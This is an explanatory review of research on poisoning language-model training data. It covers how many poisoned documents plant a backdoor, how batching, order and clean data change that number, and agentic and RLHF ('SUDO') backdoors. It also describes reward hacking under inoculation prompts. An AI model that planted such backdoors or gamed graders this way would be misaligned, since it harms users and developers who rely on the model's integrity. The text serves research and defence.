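The unit matters because developers train larger models on more text. Under a common rule, Chinchilla-optimal training, they use about 20 tokens for each parameter (each number the model learns). A model with 600 million parameters therefore trains on 12 billion tokens, and one with 13 billion parameters trains on 260 billion. At 1,680 tokens per poisoned document, a 0.1 percent share is about 7,100 documents for the small model and 155,000 for the large one. If attackers needed a constant share, poisoning would get harder as training corpora grew.

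### The pretraining runs

Souly and colleagues pretrained 72 models in four sizes, with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents scattered at random through the corpus. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens.

Researchers can check at any point in pretraining whether the trigger makes a model write gibberish. They can't yet test a backdoor that makes the model comply with harmful requests, because a model that has had no safety training complies even without the trigger.

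The score was the rise in perplexity that the trigger caused. For a text of T tokens,

perplexity = exp[−(log p1 + log p2 + … + log pT) ÷ T]

where p1 is the probability that the model gave to the first token, and so on. A perplexity of 20 means that the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. The cut-off for success, an increase above 50, is a judgment, but little depends on it. With 250 or 500 documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size by the end of training, while the runs with 100 documents never took off.

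| Parameters | Training tokens | Share of tokens in 250 poisoned documents | Poisoned documents seen when gibberish began |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | about 190 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | about 110 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | about 140–150 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | about 140–150 |

The last column comes from Anthropic's plots of the 250-document runs and shows how far training had progressed when perplexity began to climb. The smallest model's perplexity started to rise later than the others', three quarters of the way through training, and ended about 240 above normal, compared with 400 or more for the other three. With 500 documents, the differences mostly disappeared, and models of all four sizes began to produce gibberish after training on roughly 100 to 125 poisoned documents.

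### How constant is "near-constant"?

Suppose that each model size has a threshold, a number of documents below which the backdoor fails and above which it works. All four thresholds then lie between 100 and 250, so no two differ by more than a factor of 2.5, although the amount of clean data grew by a factor of almost 22. Count elasticity, which is 0 for a constant count and 1 for a constant share, can therefore be at most

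log(250 ÷ 100) ÷ log(260 ÷ 12) = 0.398 ÷ 1.336 ≈ 0.30

By the same reasoning, it can't be lower than −0.30. If the threshold were a constant share of the training data, it would have been between 2,200 and 5,400 documents for the largest model, and 250 would have had no effect on that model.

This calculation treats the threshold as N50, the count at which the behavior reaches half of its maximum increase, which makes little difference for the three larger models. The 600-million-parameter model reached an increase of about 240 with 250 documents and about 460 with 500, so 250 documents produced just over half the increase that 500 did. Its N50 is probably near the top of the range, and could lie above it if 500 documents did not produce the maximum increase. The calculation also assumes that three seeds per combination are enough to show which counts work. Three successes out of three are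 compatible with a true success rate as low as 29 percent, though the similar results at neighboring sizes make such a low rate unlikely.

A larger problem is that model size changed along with the amount of data. Suppose N50 is proportional to C^a · M^b, where C is the amount of clean data and M is the number of parameters. Under the 20-token rule, C is always 20 times M, so comparing the four sizes measures only the sum a + b. If larger models need fewer examples to learn the same thing, b is negative and a can exceed 0.3. With b at −0.5, a could be as high as 0.8, which is close to a constant share (a = 1). Souly and colleagues suspect that larger models learn more from each poisoned document, and that this offsets some of the weakening effect of the extra clean text.

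The runs with half and double the usual data isolate a. For both the 600-million and the 2-billion-parameter models, 100 documents failed and 250 worked at all three amounts of data. These amounts differ only by a factor of four, so the upper bound on a is loose, at log(2.5) ÷ log(4), or 0.66. Anthropic's plots narrow it somewhat. In the smaller model, the climb began after about 150 to 250 poisoned documents whatever the amount of clean data, which limits a to about 0.4. In the larger model, it began after 100 to 200, which limits a to 0.5. These results count against a constant share even at a fixed model size, but they don't rule out some dilution by clean data.

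Even an elasticity of 0.3 would be bad for defenders. The largest Olmo 3 pretraining run used 5.9 trillion tokens, about 23 times as many as the 13-billion-parameter model in these experiments. If 250 poisoned documents are enough for 260 billion tokens, an attacker would need about 640 for 5.9 trillion at an elasticity of 0.3, compared with about 5,700 if the poisoned share of the training data had to stay constant. The experiments stop at 13 billion parameters and Anthropic cautions that the trend may not continue, so neither figure is a forecast.

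### Poisoning rate, crowded batches and later clean text

To test other features of the mixture with less compute, Souly and colleagues resumed training Pythia 6.9B, an open model with published intermediate checkpoints, from the halfway point. They planted a different backdoor, which made the model switch from English to German after the trigger, and measured the share of triggered prompts on which it switched. They also tested ordinary prompts and prompts containing a similar but incorrect trigger, to check that the model didn't switch without the correct one.

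In these runs, 10, 25 or 50 percent of the examples in a poisoned batch carried the backdoor, and a poisoned batch came at every step, every second step or every fifth step. When the poisoned batches were further apart, the model needed more training steps to learn the backdoor, but about the same number of poisoned examples. This matches the pretraining result, with a different behavior and model family. The paper gives the run length as 100 steps in one place and 300 in another, and its stated range of overall poisoning rates, 0.1 to 5 percent, is lower than these settings imply. The comparison between settings is therefore more useful than the exact counts.

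When each poisoned batch contained more poisoned documents, the backdoor took more of them to work, though slightly fewer training steps. Souly and colleagues hypothesize from this result that a model needs a certain number of sequential gradient steps on poisoned data. The hypothesis makes sense, because examples in the same batch are averaged into one update, while examples in separate batches produce successive updates that each build on the last.

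In an extreme version of the test, where batches contained only poisoned examples, the backdoor was strong after four batches. With 1,024 examples per batch, that is about 4,100 poisoned examples but only four updates, so neither the number of examples nor the number of updates stays constant across all conditions. The two counts are hard to tell apart in the main pretraining runs because few of the 250 documents scattered among billions of tokens are likely to share a batch, so each document produces roughly one poisoned update.

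There is also some evidence against the hypothesis. In *Homeopathic Learning*, fine-tuning runs with batch sizes of 16, 32 and 64 produced no German replies, even though they took 2 to 16 times as many steps as runs with larger batches. Evidently, spreading the poison over more updates isn't always enough to produce the behavior.

The researchers ran the all-poison test from three points in Pythia's training, after 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 steps. The model had trained on four times as much clean text by the last point as by the first, but this made no difference to the number of poisoned batches needed. They used the same low learning rate at all three points to rule out the effect of a changing rate. With the original, higher rates, the count was similar, but the results were noisier at the earliest point.

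When Souly and colleagues continued training on clean data for at least 1,700 steps after the poisoning, the backdoor slowly weakened. The speed depended on how they had mixed in the poison, although every mixture had produced a nearly perfect backdoor beforehand. One backdoor faded faster than another at first but was stronger after 3,000 steps, so a single measure of durability would be incomplete. The researchers draw no general rule because they compared only three mixtures.

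This decay may affect the count of 250. Random placement puts some of the poisoned documents near the end of training, with little clean text after them. An attacker whose documents all came early might need more.

### Fine-tuning with up to 100,000 examples

Fine-tuning allows a better test of data volume, since the amount of data can vary while the starting model stays the same. Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests when they contained the trigger and to refuse them otherwise. They ran each setting five times and reported the median. Increasing the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed how the attack's success rate depended on the number of poisoned examples, and the models continued to refuse harmful requests that lacked the trigger.

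The researchers also searched for a simple formula that fitted the results:

success rate = 0.86 · n^(−0.86^β)

where n is the size of the dataset and β is the number of poisoned examples. The formula reaches half of its maximum at about 15 poisoned examples for n = 1,000 and about 19 for n = 100,000, which gives a count elasticity of 0.04. They warn that many other formulas would fit about as well, so this is better read as a summary of their data than as a law.

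The matched refusals limit what the Llama result can show. The researchers added one refusal with every poisoned example, so poisoned examples always made up half of the harmful requests, and only the amount of harmless instruction data varied independently. The experiment shows that 100 times more harmless chat doesn't protect a model, but not what would happen if the same 50 poisoned examples were mixed with 5,000 refusals, which might be closer to a developer's real safety data.

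The experiments on GPT-3.5-turbo, fine-tuned through OpenAI's public interface, partly fill this gap. One set repeated the harmful-request backdoor and again found that clean data had little effect, though the model needed more poisoned examples than Llama did. OpenAI doesn't publish how its fine-tuning works, so the reason is unclear. The other set planted the switch to German among ordinary English questions and answers, with no matched refusals. The backdoor's success rate passed 80 percent somewhere between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset held 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples in all. The elasticity is then at most log(90 ÷ 50) ÷ log(100), or 0.13. That is less than half the bound from pretraining, and because every run used the same model, model size can't have offset an effect of dataset size. However, most results for the largest dataset come from a single run each.

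Other training choices mattered much more than the amount of clean data. Raising the learning-rate multiplier for GPT-3.5-turbo from 1 to 16 cut the number of poisoned examples needed for 80 percent success from 90 to 20, a factor of 4.5. A hundredfold increase in clean data changed the number by a factor of less than 1.8. The figures "about 250 documents" and "50 to 90 examples" therefore depend on the training recipe as much as on the backdoor. The experiments support the conclusion that, with the recipe held fixed, the number of poisoned examples needed changes little as clean data grow.

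The order of the data mattered too. When all the poison came at the start of Llama's fine-tuning, enough clean data afterwards nearly eliminated the backdoor. When it came at the end, 100 or more poisoned examples worked very well but 20 did not, even though 20 examples at the start left some effect. Souly and colleagues had no good explanation for this, but they suspect that clean fine-tuning moves the weights to a place from which the backdoor is harder to learn. Consistent with this, less clean fine-tuning beforehand reduced the number of poisoned examples needed at the end. When the learning rate fell steadily during training, poison at the end failed because the updates had become too small.

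### Why clean data might matter so little

The amount of clean data may have little effect in these experiments because none of it contains the trigger. The model gets no examples of the trigger followed by normal text, so training on clean data weakens the backdoor only slowly. This explanation is more likely than the idea that larger models learn more from each example, which could hide the effect of dilution in pretraining but can't explain the fine-tuning results, where the model stayed the same. If it is right, the kind of clean data could matter a great deal even where the amount doesn't.

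Prompted by the near-constant result, Seddik and Seddik (2026) offer a mathematical account in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*. They analyze how strong a trigger must be in a small classifier when a fraction π of one class carries it. As π shrinks, the required strength grows in proportion to π^(−1/2) if the classifier's internal features stay fixed during training, but only in proportion to π^(−1/4) if the classifier can learn new features, as modern networks do.

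If the clean data grow 20-fold while the number of poisoned examples stays the same, the attacker needs a trigger about 4.5 times as strong in a classifier with fixed features, but only 2.1 times as strong in one that learns its features. This helps explain why dilution protects modern networks less than older theory suggested. It doesn't explain why the number of poisoned examples needed would stay constant as the dataset grows, because in this theoretical model the success of a trigger of fixed strength still depends on the fraction of the data that is poisoned.

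### Later experiments and the questions left open

Several fine-tuning studies have since planted simple backdoors with fewer examples. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) used 5 to 250 poisoned examples in datasets of 1,000 to 10,000, and the triggered response became nearly universal once there were 20 to 50 of them. *PoisonForge* (2026) reports a mean success rate of 38.8 percent across 12 models with 10 poisoned examples. Those 10 made up 1 percent of the training set, so this result alone can't separate the effect of the number of poisoned examples from the effect of their share.

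*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) tested the most closely spaced counts of these studies, with three seeds at every number from 15 to 24. Mean success rose from 31 percent at 15 examples to 94 percent at 24. Results varied most at 22, where some random draws of examples produced an effective backdoor and others didn't. The rise is steep enough that it can reasonably be called a threshold, but it would look like a vertical jump if the counts tested were 100, 250 and 500.

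These counts describe easy tasks. Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviors need more examples, and when Pallakonda and colleagues fine-tuned tool-using agents, no run with fewer than 750 examples succeeded. Some triggers may be infeasible to plant at all. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) proves that if no efficient method can learn the rule that separates triggers from other inputs, then no efficient attack that works through the labels of poisoned data can plant that rule.

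Researchers also haven't settled whether a backdoor planted in pretraining survives the training that turns a base model into an assistant. In a small test, Souly and colleagues gave their German-switching models further examples of German questions answered in English, as a stand-in for safety training. About 100 of these examples cut the backdoor's success rate to below 30 percent in GPT-3.5-turbo, and 2,000 cut it almost to zero in Pythia. According to Souly and colleagues' review of earlier work, the gibberish backdoor in Yiming Zhang and colleagues' study persisted through SFT and DPO, but backdoors for harmful requests mostly did not.

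Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested whether a complex backdoor, one that makes an agent issue an attacker's command, could survive later training. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on poisoned text, then used clean SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning to turn them into agents that issue computer commands. The backdoor survived this training when 0.1 percent of the corpus, or roughly 500,000 documents, was poisoned. Given 32 attempts per prompt, the largest agent issued the attacker's command at least once on 92.7 percent of prompts with one type of trigger and on 10.5 percent with another.

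With 250 documents, the success rate was 0 percent at all three model sizes, in one run for each combination of size and trigger tested. So 250 documents are not enough for every backdoor. This doesn't refute the earlier result, because the behavior was harder and Hu and colleagues tested these agents only after post-training, while the gibberish models had no post-training. With the harder trigger, the success rate in the largest model was 1.4 percent with 2,500 documents and 0.8 percent with 50,000.

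We also can't tell from these runs whether the count is constant for complex behaviors. With 50,000 documents and the same trigger, the success rate was 0.6 percent in the smallest model, 20.8 percent in the middle one and 0.8 percent in the largest, each trained with an amount of clean data suited to its size. Each figure comes from one seed, and success in repeated runs of the largest model at the 0.1 percent rate ranged from 3.8 to 20 percent, so the pattern could be noise.

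Evidence is mixed on whether larger models retain more of the effect of pretraining poison. In Hu and colleagues' experiments at the 0.1 percent rate, the attack's success rate after all post-training rose with model size, from 13.1 to 51.9 to 92.7 percent for the easier trigger. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026), which still measures poison as a percentage of tokens, tested whether planted text could make models favor one named entity over another. After SFT, about 40 percent of the effect remained in a model with 65 million parameters, but less than 15 percent remained in models with 709 million and 1.3 billion. The studies tested different behaviors, model sizes and post-training recipes, any of which could explain the disagreement.

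## Varying the clean data: when the share or kind of other data changes the count

In Souly and colleagues' backdoor experiments, the amount of clean data barely changed how many poisoned examples an attack needed. For other behaviors, clean data sometimes dilutes the behavior, so that the poisoned share matters, and sometimes brings out a behavior that the poisoned examples can't produce alone.

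### Clean data that bring out a backdoor

The clearest case of clean data strengthening the effect of poisoned data comes from *Homeopathic Learning*, which Matt Clarke, Jan Dubiński and colleagues published in November 2026. They told the model Qwen3-8B to answer everything in German, then asked it to continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. They kept only replies that were plain lists of integers, so the 5,000 poisoned examples contain no German. Such lists can still pass a trait from one copy of a model to another through patterns in the numbers, an effect called subliminal learning. The clean examples were lists that the same model wrote without the German instruction, for users with other names or no name.

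The researchers fine-tuned a fresh copy of Qwen3-8B on these lists and then gave it everyday prompts such as "Tell me a short story." After training on the 5,000 poisoned lists alone, the model never answered in German. After training on the same lists plus 100,000 clean ones, it answered Michael in German 72 percent of the time and never answered other users in German.

Longer training doesn't explain the difference. When the model trained on the 5,000 poisoned lists for as many steps as the largest mixture took, it still gave no German answers. Training on 100,000 poisoned lists without clean data produced German answers at most 4 percent of the time. The names were essential, since the rate was zero in all nine settings where the researchers removed them from the examples.

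They also held the total at 30,000 lists and varied the poisoned share. The German rate was 0 percent with no poison, peaked at 58.7 percent with a 30 percent share, and returned to 0 when every list was poisoned. In a second set of runs, the rate peaked at a 35 percent share and was only 36.7 percent at a 30 percent share, so the height and position of the peak are uncertain. The rise and fall appeared again with Spanish and French. A Hill curve can't fit this shape.

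A smaller model, Gemma-3-4b-it, needed far fewer poisoned lists to learn to answer Michael in German when the training set also contained clean data. Without clean data, the rate of German answers reached 50 percent at about 75,000 poisoned lists and eventually reached 100 percent. With 3,000 poisoned lists in a training set of 30,000, the rate was 42.7 percent. With 2,500 poisoned lists and 97,500 clean ones, it was 92 percent, though in a single run. N50 therefore fell from about 75,000 to just over 3,000, and then to below 2,500, as clean data increased. Between the two mixtures with clean data, the count elasticity was below −0.14.

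### Bird names, reward hacking and handwritten digits

Nobody can see the trait in number lists, so the researchers looked for the same effect in data where the poison is visible. In one experiment, Michael asks for a bird species 600 times and gets outdated names from an 1838 book. In the clean examples, James and Alice ask the same thing and get names from that book that are still in use.

With the archaic names alone, at most 10 percent of the answers to Michael's general questions sounded as if they came from the 19th century. Adding 20,000 clean examples raised this to 71.9 percent for Qwen and 77.3 percent for Gemma, while the average for other names stayed at or below 6.1 percent. The judge model was lenient, though. When a person checked 220 of the Gemma answers it had counted, only 55.5 percent showed a coherent 19th-century persona, and much of the rest contained only archaic fragments.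 The true rates may be little more than half those reported, but the contrast between names still holds because the fragments also appeared only for Michael.

The reward-hacking experiment is more relevant to safety. Reward hacking means satisfying a grading rule while defeating its purpose. For example, a model asked for a definition might reply with a string of keywords because the grader counts keywords. Some developers add an "inoculation prompt", an instruction that openly asks for the bad behavior, to training examples of reward hacking so that the model links the behavior to the instruction and behaves well otherwise. In this experiment, the inoculation prompt was the trigger, and the clean examples were the model's own answers to similar tasks under an ordinary assistant prompt.

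Every training set had 970 examples, so the number of training steps never changed. When all 970 were poisoned, 6.7 percent of answers to unrelated questions under the inoculation prompt were misaligned, compared with 4.3 percent for the untrained model. When only 194 were poisoned, the rate was 15.7 percent under the inoculation prompt and 4.5 percent under the ordinary prompt. Replacing four fifths of the poisoned examples with clean ones more than doubled the misalignment rate, but only under the prompt that had accompanied the poisoned examples.

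Missing clean data can change which feature a small image classifier associates with a label. The researchers put a white patch on 500 pictures of the digits 0 to 4, labeled them all as 7, and included correctly labeled 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s without the patch. The trained network classified only 9.8 percent of patched 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s as 7, but it also misclassified 83.5 percent of ordinary 0s to 4s as 7, so it had largely associated 7 with the shapes of the digits rather than the patch. Adding 9,000 correctly labeled 0s to 4s without the patch corrected this, and the network then classified 60.5 percent of the patched 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s as 7.

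Here, the clean digits both stopped the network from misreading ordinary 0s through 4s and extended the backdoor to digits that the attacker had never poisoned. In the experiments of Pallakonda and colleagues, benign data had only the first effect. It made the backdoor depend on its trigger but didn't reduce the number of poisoned examples needed.

### The wrong clean data, and too little poison

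Adding 9,000 correctly labeled 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s instead of 0s to 4s lowered the classifier's backdoor rate to 6.2 percent. The kind of clean data also mattered for the language models. With general instruction data, they gave no answers in German and adopted the 19th-century persona in at most 1 answer in 200. In the bird experiment, the persona was most common when the clean data gave the modern names of the same species that the poisoned examples named. With 200 poisoned examples in a set of 5,000, this clean data led to persona rates of 60.1 percent for Qwen and 74.3 percent for Gemma, compared with 39.8 and 32.0 percent when the clean data named other birds from the same book.

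Reward hacking was a partial exception. The misalignment rate was 6.7 percent with poison alone, 9.7 percent with general instructions as the clean data, and 6.0 percent with math problems. Unrelated data don't cancel the effect when some matching data remain. In a mixture of 10,000 poisoned and 20,000 clean number lists, replacing half the clean lists with instruction data lowered the German rate from 33.6 percent to 28.4 or 10.4 percent, depending on who wrote the answers.

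Even with matching clean data, the model needs enough poisoned examples to learn the behavior. With 100,000 clean lists, Qwen never answered in German after training on 400 poisoned lists. It answered in German 18 percent of the time with 500 poisoned lists, 33 percent with 650, 70 percent with 1,500 and 72 percent with 5,000. The rate levels off at about 72 percent, and the N50, the number of poisoned lists at which it reaches half of that (36 percent), is roughly 700.

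The minimum of about 500 depends on the batch size, which was 128 in these runs. The minimum seems to fall near the point where a batch contains one poisoned example on average. In separate runs with 500 poisoned lists, the peak rate was 10 to 24 percent with 25,000 or 50,000 clean lists, but 0 to 6 percent with 100,000 or 200,000. Clean data helped the poisoning at first and then diluted it. With 1,500 poisoned lists, the rate did not decline this way even with 400,000 clean lists.

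### A regression model of the effect

The researchers explain these results with a small regression model. The poisoned lists always combine the task of continuing numbers with the name Michael, so the student (the model in training) can fit them by linking the trait to either one. Training favors the link that requires the smaller change to the student's weights. The researchers assume that this is the link to the task, because a network represents a whole task more strongly than one name. Everyday questions don't involve number lists, so the German never appears. Clean lists rule out the link to the task, because they contain the task without the trait.

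To put this into numbers, let θ be the size of the trait in the poisoned data, t the part that the student attributes to the task, and g the part it attributes to the trigger. Training minimizes

n_p · (θ − t − g)² + q · n_c · t² + a · t² + c · g²

- **n_p** is the number of poisoned examples. The first term is the error on them.
- **n_c** is the number of clean examples. They don't show the trait, so any t counts as an error on them.
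- **q** runs from 0 to 1 and measures how closely the clean task matches the poisoned one.
- **a** and **c** measure how strongly training resists changing t and g. They have the same effect as a further trait-free examples with only the task and c with only the trigger. The assumption that the task is easier to blame means that a is much smaller than c.

At the minimum, the slopes with respect to t and g are zero, which gives

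(a + q · n_c) · t = c · g = n_p · (θ − t − g)

So t equals g · c/(a + q · n_c), and the part the student hasn't learned, θ − t − g, equals g · c/n_p. These two parts and g add up to θ. Dividing g by θ gives L, the fraction of the trait that the student attributes to the trigger and therefore shows when Michael asks an everyday question:

L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q · n_c))

The term c/n_p reflects a shortage of poison, and c/(a + q · n_c) reflects confusion between trigger and task. Adding clean data shrinks only the second term, so L cannot exceed 1/(1 + c/n_p) no matter how much is added. The model therefore predicts a minimum amount of poison.

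The researchers illustrate the formula with a = 50 and c = 1,500. For 5,000 poisoned lists and no clean ones, c/n_p is 0.3 and c/a is 30, so L = 1/31.3, or about 0.03. The table uses the same constants, with q = 1.

| Poisoned lists | Clean lists | Attributed to the trigger (L) | Attributed to the task | Not learned | German answers to Michael in the experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.96 | 0.01 | 0% |
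| 100,000 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.97 | 0.00 | at most 4% |
| 5,000 | 100,000 | 0.76 | 0.01 | 0.23 | 72% |
| 500 | 100,000 | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.75 | 18% |

If the 100,000 clean examples are unrelated (q = 0), L for 5,000 poisoned lists stays at 0.03. The order of the rows is better evidence for the model than the similarity between L and the measured rates. That similarity isn't a test of the model, because the constants are only illustrative and L is a fraction of a trait rather than a share of answers.

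Measurements inside two trained students also support the explanation. The researchers found the direction in which the original model's internal activations move when it is told to answer in German. In the student trained only on poison, activations had shifted 100 units in that direction on prompts from Michael and 51 on prompts from other users. In the student trained on the mixture, activations had shifted 600 units on prompts from Michael, while the shift on prompts from other users was almost at right angles to the German direction.

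The formula does not explain several results. With a = 50 and c = 1,500, poison alone can never raise L above 0.032, yet Gemma answered Michael in German after training on 50,000 or more poisoned lists without clean data. Qwen did so after only 30,000 (at rates of 28 to 70 percent) when the researchers added the name after the German-instructed model had written the lists. Under the formula, more data of both kinds should also always help. But when the lists came from a misaligned model, 4,743 poisoned and 95,257 clean lists produced a misalignment rate of 70 percent, while 150,000 of each produced 26 percent. The formula also omits batches and the optimizer, although both mattered. Gemma never answered in German when the researchers replaced the usual optimizer, AdamW, with plain gradient descent.

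### When clean data contradict the poison

The regression also suggests when the share of poisoned data should matter. Suppose there is no trigger, so the student can attribute the trait only to the task. Minimizing what remains of the expression gives

t/θ = n_p / (n_p + q · n_c + a)

If the clean examples match the poisoned ones (q = 1) and a is small by comparison, this is the poisoned share of the data. If they are unrelated (q = 0), only the number of poisoned examples matters. In this simplified account, clean data dilute a behavior to the extent that they show the model doing the opposite in similar situations.

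Qwen3-8B gave misaligned answers to 19 to 25 percent of general questions after training on 1,500 examples of risky financial advice without a trigger. Adding 30,000 general instruction examples lowered the rate to 3.4 to 6.4 percent, about the same as the original model's 4.8 percent. But when the researchers put an inoculation prompt on the bad advice and added the same clean data, the model still gave misaligned answers to 49 to 54 percent of questions with that prompt. Testing only without the prompt would have suggested that diluting the bad advice had solved the problem.

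Many experiments report a share without showing that the share is what matters. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), models trained on 6,000 examples with different mixtures of correct and incorrect answers became mildly misaligned when 25 percent of the health advice or 75 percent of the code was bad. Because every set held 6,000 examples, these thresholds could equally be counts of 1,500 and 4,500. An internal feature associated with misalignment was already active at 5 percent, or 300 examples, when the behavioral score was still zero. The threshold therefore also depends on what the experimenter measures.

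### Preference data that needed about 5 percent poison

An older result on chatbot training is ambiguous in the same way. In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) attacked Llama 2 models through reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this training method, people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the chatbot learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. In the attack, a dishonest annotator adds the word "SUDO" to harmful prompts and marks the more harmful answer as the better one.

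The reward model was easy to corrupt. With 0.5 percent of the comparisons poisoned (212 of them), the smaller reward model preferred the safe answer in 42.5 percent of triggered pairs, down from 73 percent. But the chatbot began to comply with harmful requests only when about 5 percent of the data were poisoned, at both model sizes tested (7 and 13 billion parameters).

The gap probably comes from the extra stage. In supervised fine-tuning, an attacker can supply the harmful answer for the model to copy, but here the chatbot must write one itself before the reward model can reward it. More poison strengthens the reward model's preference for harmful answers and gives the chatbot more prompts on which it might produce one. Rando and Tramèr also suspect that the method tolerates wrong labels because honest annotators often disagree.

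With 3 percent of the comparisons poisoned, the attack failed after one pass of reinforcement learning and worked after two, though less well than with 5 percent after one. Two passes at 3 percent show the chatbot more poisoned prompts than one pass at 5 percent, so Rando and Tramèr infer that the rate matters more than the absolute number. The inference is weak, because a second pass repeats the same prompts and the reward model had still learned from fewer poisoned comparisons than at 5 percent. Rando and Tramèr also never varied the size of the dataset, 5 percent of which was about 2,100 comparisons. A narrower attack needed a smaller share, with 3 percent being enough when all the poison concerned murder, but the backdoor then worked mainly on that topic.

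### Knowledge that appears above a critical share

Experiments on learning facts give stronger evidence of a real threshold in the share of data. Gu, Lyu and colleagues pretrained models on web text mixed with invented biographies in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025). A model with 70 million parameters recalled almost nothing about 320,000 people until the biographies made up more than a quarter of its training data. A model with 410 million parameters, trained on 1.28 million biographies, recalled almost nothing at a 30 percent share and 80 percent of the facts at 40 percent. The validation loss also changed abruptly, so the jump isn't just an effect of all-or-nothing scoring.

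To separate the effect of share from that of exposure, Gu and colleagues held the share at 20 percent and trained the smaller model 16 times as long. The model saw each biography about 3,000 times but still recalled almost none of them, so repetition alone was evidently not enough.

They explain the threshold by comparing training to packing a knapsack. A model can store only a limited amount of information, and training uses the space for whatever lowers the average loss most. Let r be the biographies' share of training, p the frequency of one fact within the biographies, and v the improvement on web text from one more unit of capacity. Storing facts pays off when

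r · p > (1 − r) · v

Below this point, the model does better by using its capacity for web text, and longer training doesn't change this. Larger models have already captured the easier patterns in web text, so v is smaller for them and they start learning facts when facts make up a smaller share of the training data.

The same inequality implies that a model can learn more when some of its training data is removed. If the biographies' share of training stays the same, deleting some of them makes the remaining ones appear more often, which raises p. In the 410-million-parameter model, keeping a random 25 percent of the biographies raised recall over the full set of biographies from near zero to 23.5 percent. Keeping 56 percent raised it to 39.8 percent, but keeping 62.5 percent left it near zero.

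A nearly constant count across model sizes is also consistent with a threshold share at every size. Gu and colleagues found that the minimum frequency at which a model learns a fact falls roughly as M^(−1.15), where M is the number of parameters. If the training data grow in proportion to M, the required number of occurrences is proportional to M · M^(−1.15), or M^(−0.15), which is almost constant. This probably doesn't fully explain the results for simple backdoors, because the count also stayed nearly constant when Souly and colleagues fine-tuned one model with different amounts of data. A backdoor is a single rule that every poisoned example repeats, so it should need much less capacity than a million separate biographies.

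### Overall quality falls gradually

Poison can also make a model worse at predicting ordinary text, whether or not it plants a backdoor. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, measured this damage in models with 135 million to 1.3 billion parameters. Their poisoned examples contained a trigger followed by random characters or a French translation. For a poisoned share ε, they compared each model's perplexity on clean text with that of a clean model at the same stage of training:

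damage = (perplexity of poisoned model ÷ perplexity of clean model) − 1 ≈ C · ε^a

Both C and the exponent a changed during training and with model size, so no single exponent describes all the runs. But the exponent generally wasn't a whole number, which isn't easy to explain. If training ends at a smooth minimum of the loss, a small share ε of poison moves the weights by a distance proportional to ε. Near the minimum, the loss rises with the square of that distance, so the damage should be proportional to ε², and doubling the poison should quadruple the damage.

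Halder and colleagues propose that training stops before the model reaches the bottom. Some changes to the weights affect the loss so weakly that the model learns them very slowly. After training time T, the clean signal still left to learn has shrunk in proportion to T^(−β), while the influence of the poison has grown in proportion to ε · T^γ. The two are of similar size when T is about ε^(−1/(β+γ)), and each is then proportional to ε^(β/(β+γ)). The damage depends on the square of these quantities, which gives

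a = 2β / (β + γ)

With β = 2 and γ = 1, for example, a is 4/3, and doubling the poisoned share multiplies the damage by about 2.5. The argument depends on real training runs ending near this balance point, which Halder and colleagues haven't shown. Their experiments also don't fully separate share from count, because at a given stage of training, a model with twice the share has seen about twice as much poison. Still, the measured damage grows smoothly with the share, without the sharp threshold of the biography experiments. A backdoor that needs only a tiny share of the corpus may barely affect a model's overall quality.

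### Testing suspicious examples in their original background

Suppose the bakery's chatbot is curt with customers who mention the Elm Street shop. The engineer suspects 600 chats from that shop, fine-tunes a fresh model on them alone and finds no curtness. This doesn't rule them out as the cause, because chats from the other shops may have supplied the contrast that tied the curtness to Elm Street. She should test the 600 chats together with those from the other shops, in the original proportions, and ask questions that mention Elm Street as well as questions that don't. *Homeopathic Learning* raises a similar concern about models that learn from the outputs of several specialized models, one of which has an unwanted trait. The new model might show the trait only in that specialized model's domain, so a general evaluation could miss it.

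Removal experiments can mislead in the opposite direction. In the mixture of 5,000 poisoned and 100,000 clean number lists, deleting the clean lists would reduce the German rate from 72 percent to zero. The clean lists are therefore a necessary set, even though none of them promotes German. An investigator who deleted them would remove the behavior but keep the poisoned lists, which could produce the backdoor again if someone added new lists in the same format.

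A reported count therefore needs a description of the data around it. The German backdoor took about 500 poisoned number lists among 100,000 clean ones in the same format, with Qwen3-8B fine-tuned for ten epochs at a batch size of 128. When instruction data replaced the clean lists, even 10,000 poisoned lists weren't enough.

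## Varying diversity and complexity at a fixed number of examples

Two training sets of 1,000 distinct examples can differ greatly in variety. One might hold 1,000 rewordings of a single request, and the other 1,000 unrelated requests. To test whether variety matters, an experimenter has to hold everything else fixed, as the engineer did when she compared new sign-off chats with repeated ones. Runs with fewer distinct examples therefore repeat each one more often.

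Suppose the bakery's chatbot has started steering customers toward the most expensive item. The training examples that promote this behavior can vary in wording (one question about birthday cakes, phrased many ways), topic (cakes, bread, catering), task (recommending a product, drafting an email, answering a complaint) and document type (chats, newsletters, price lists). Changing the task usually changes the wording too, so the experimenter should vary one of these at a time and match the others as closely as possible. Document type needs particular care because format alone can change how far a behavior spreads, as Li and colleagues found when they rewrote bad advice as code.

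### A grid for variety

In every run in the invented grid below, the engineer trains the model on 3,200 pushy chats and the same set of ordinary chats. The engineer then asks the chatbot about gift vouchers, which none of the pushy chats cover, and counts how often it pushes the expensive option.

| Distinct chats | Times each appears | Topics | Pushy replies if more of the same helps | Pushy replies if only new topics help |
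|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 16 | 1 | 10% | 5% |
| 3,200 | 1 | 1 | 70% | 5% |
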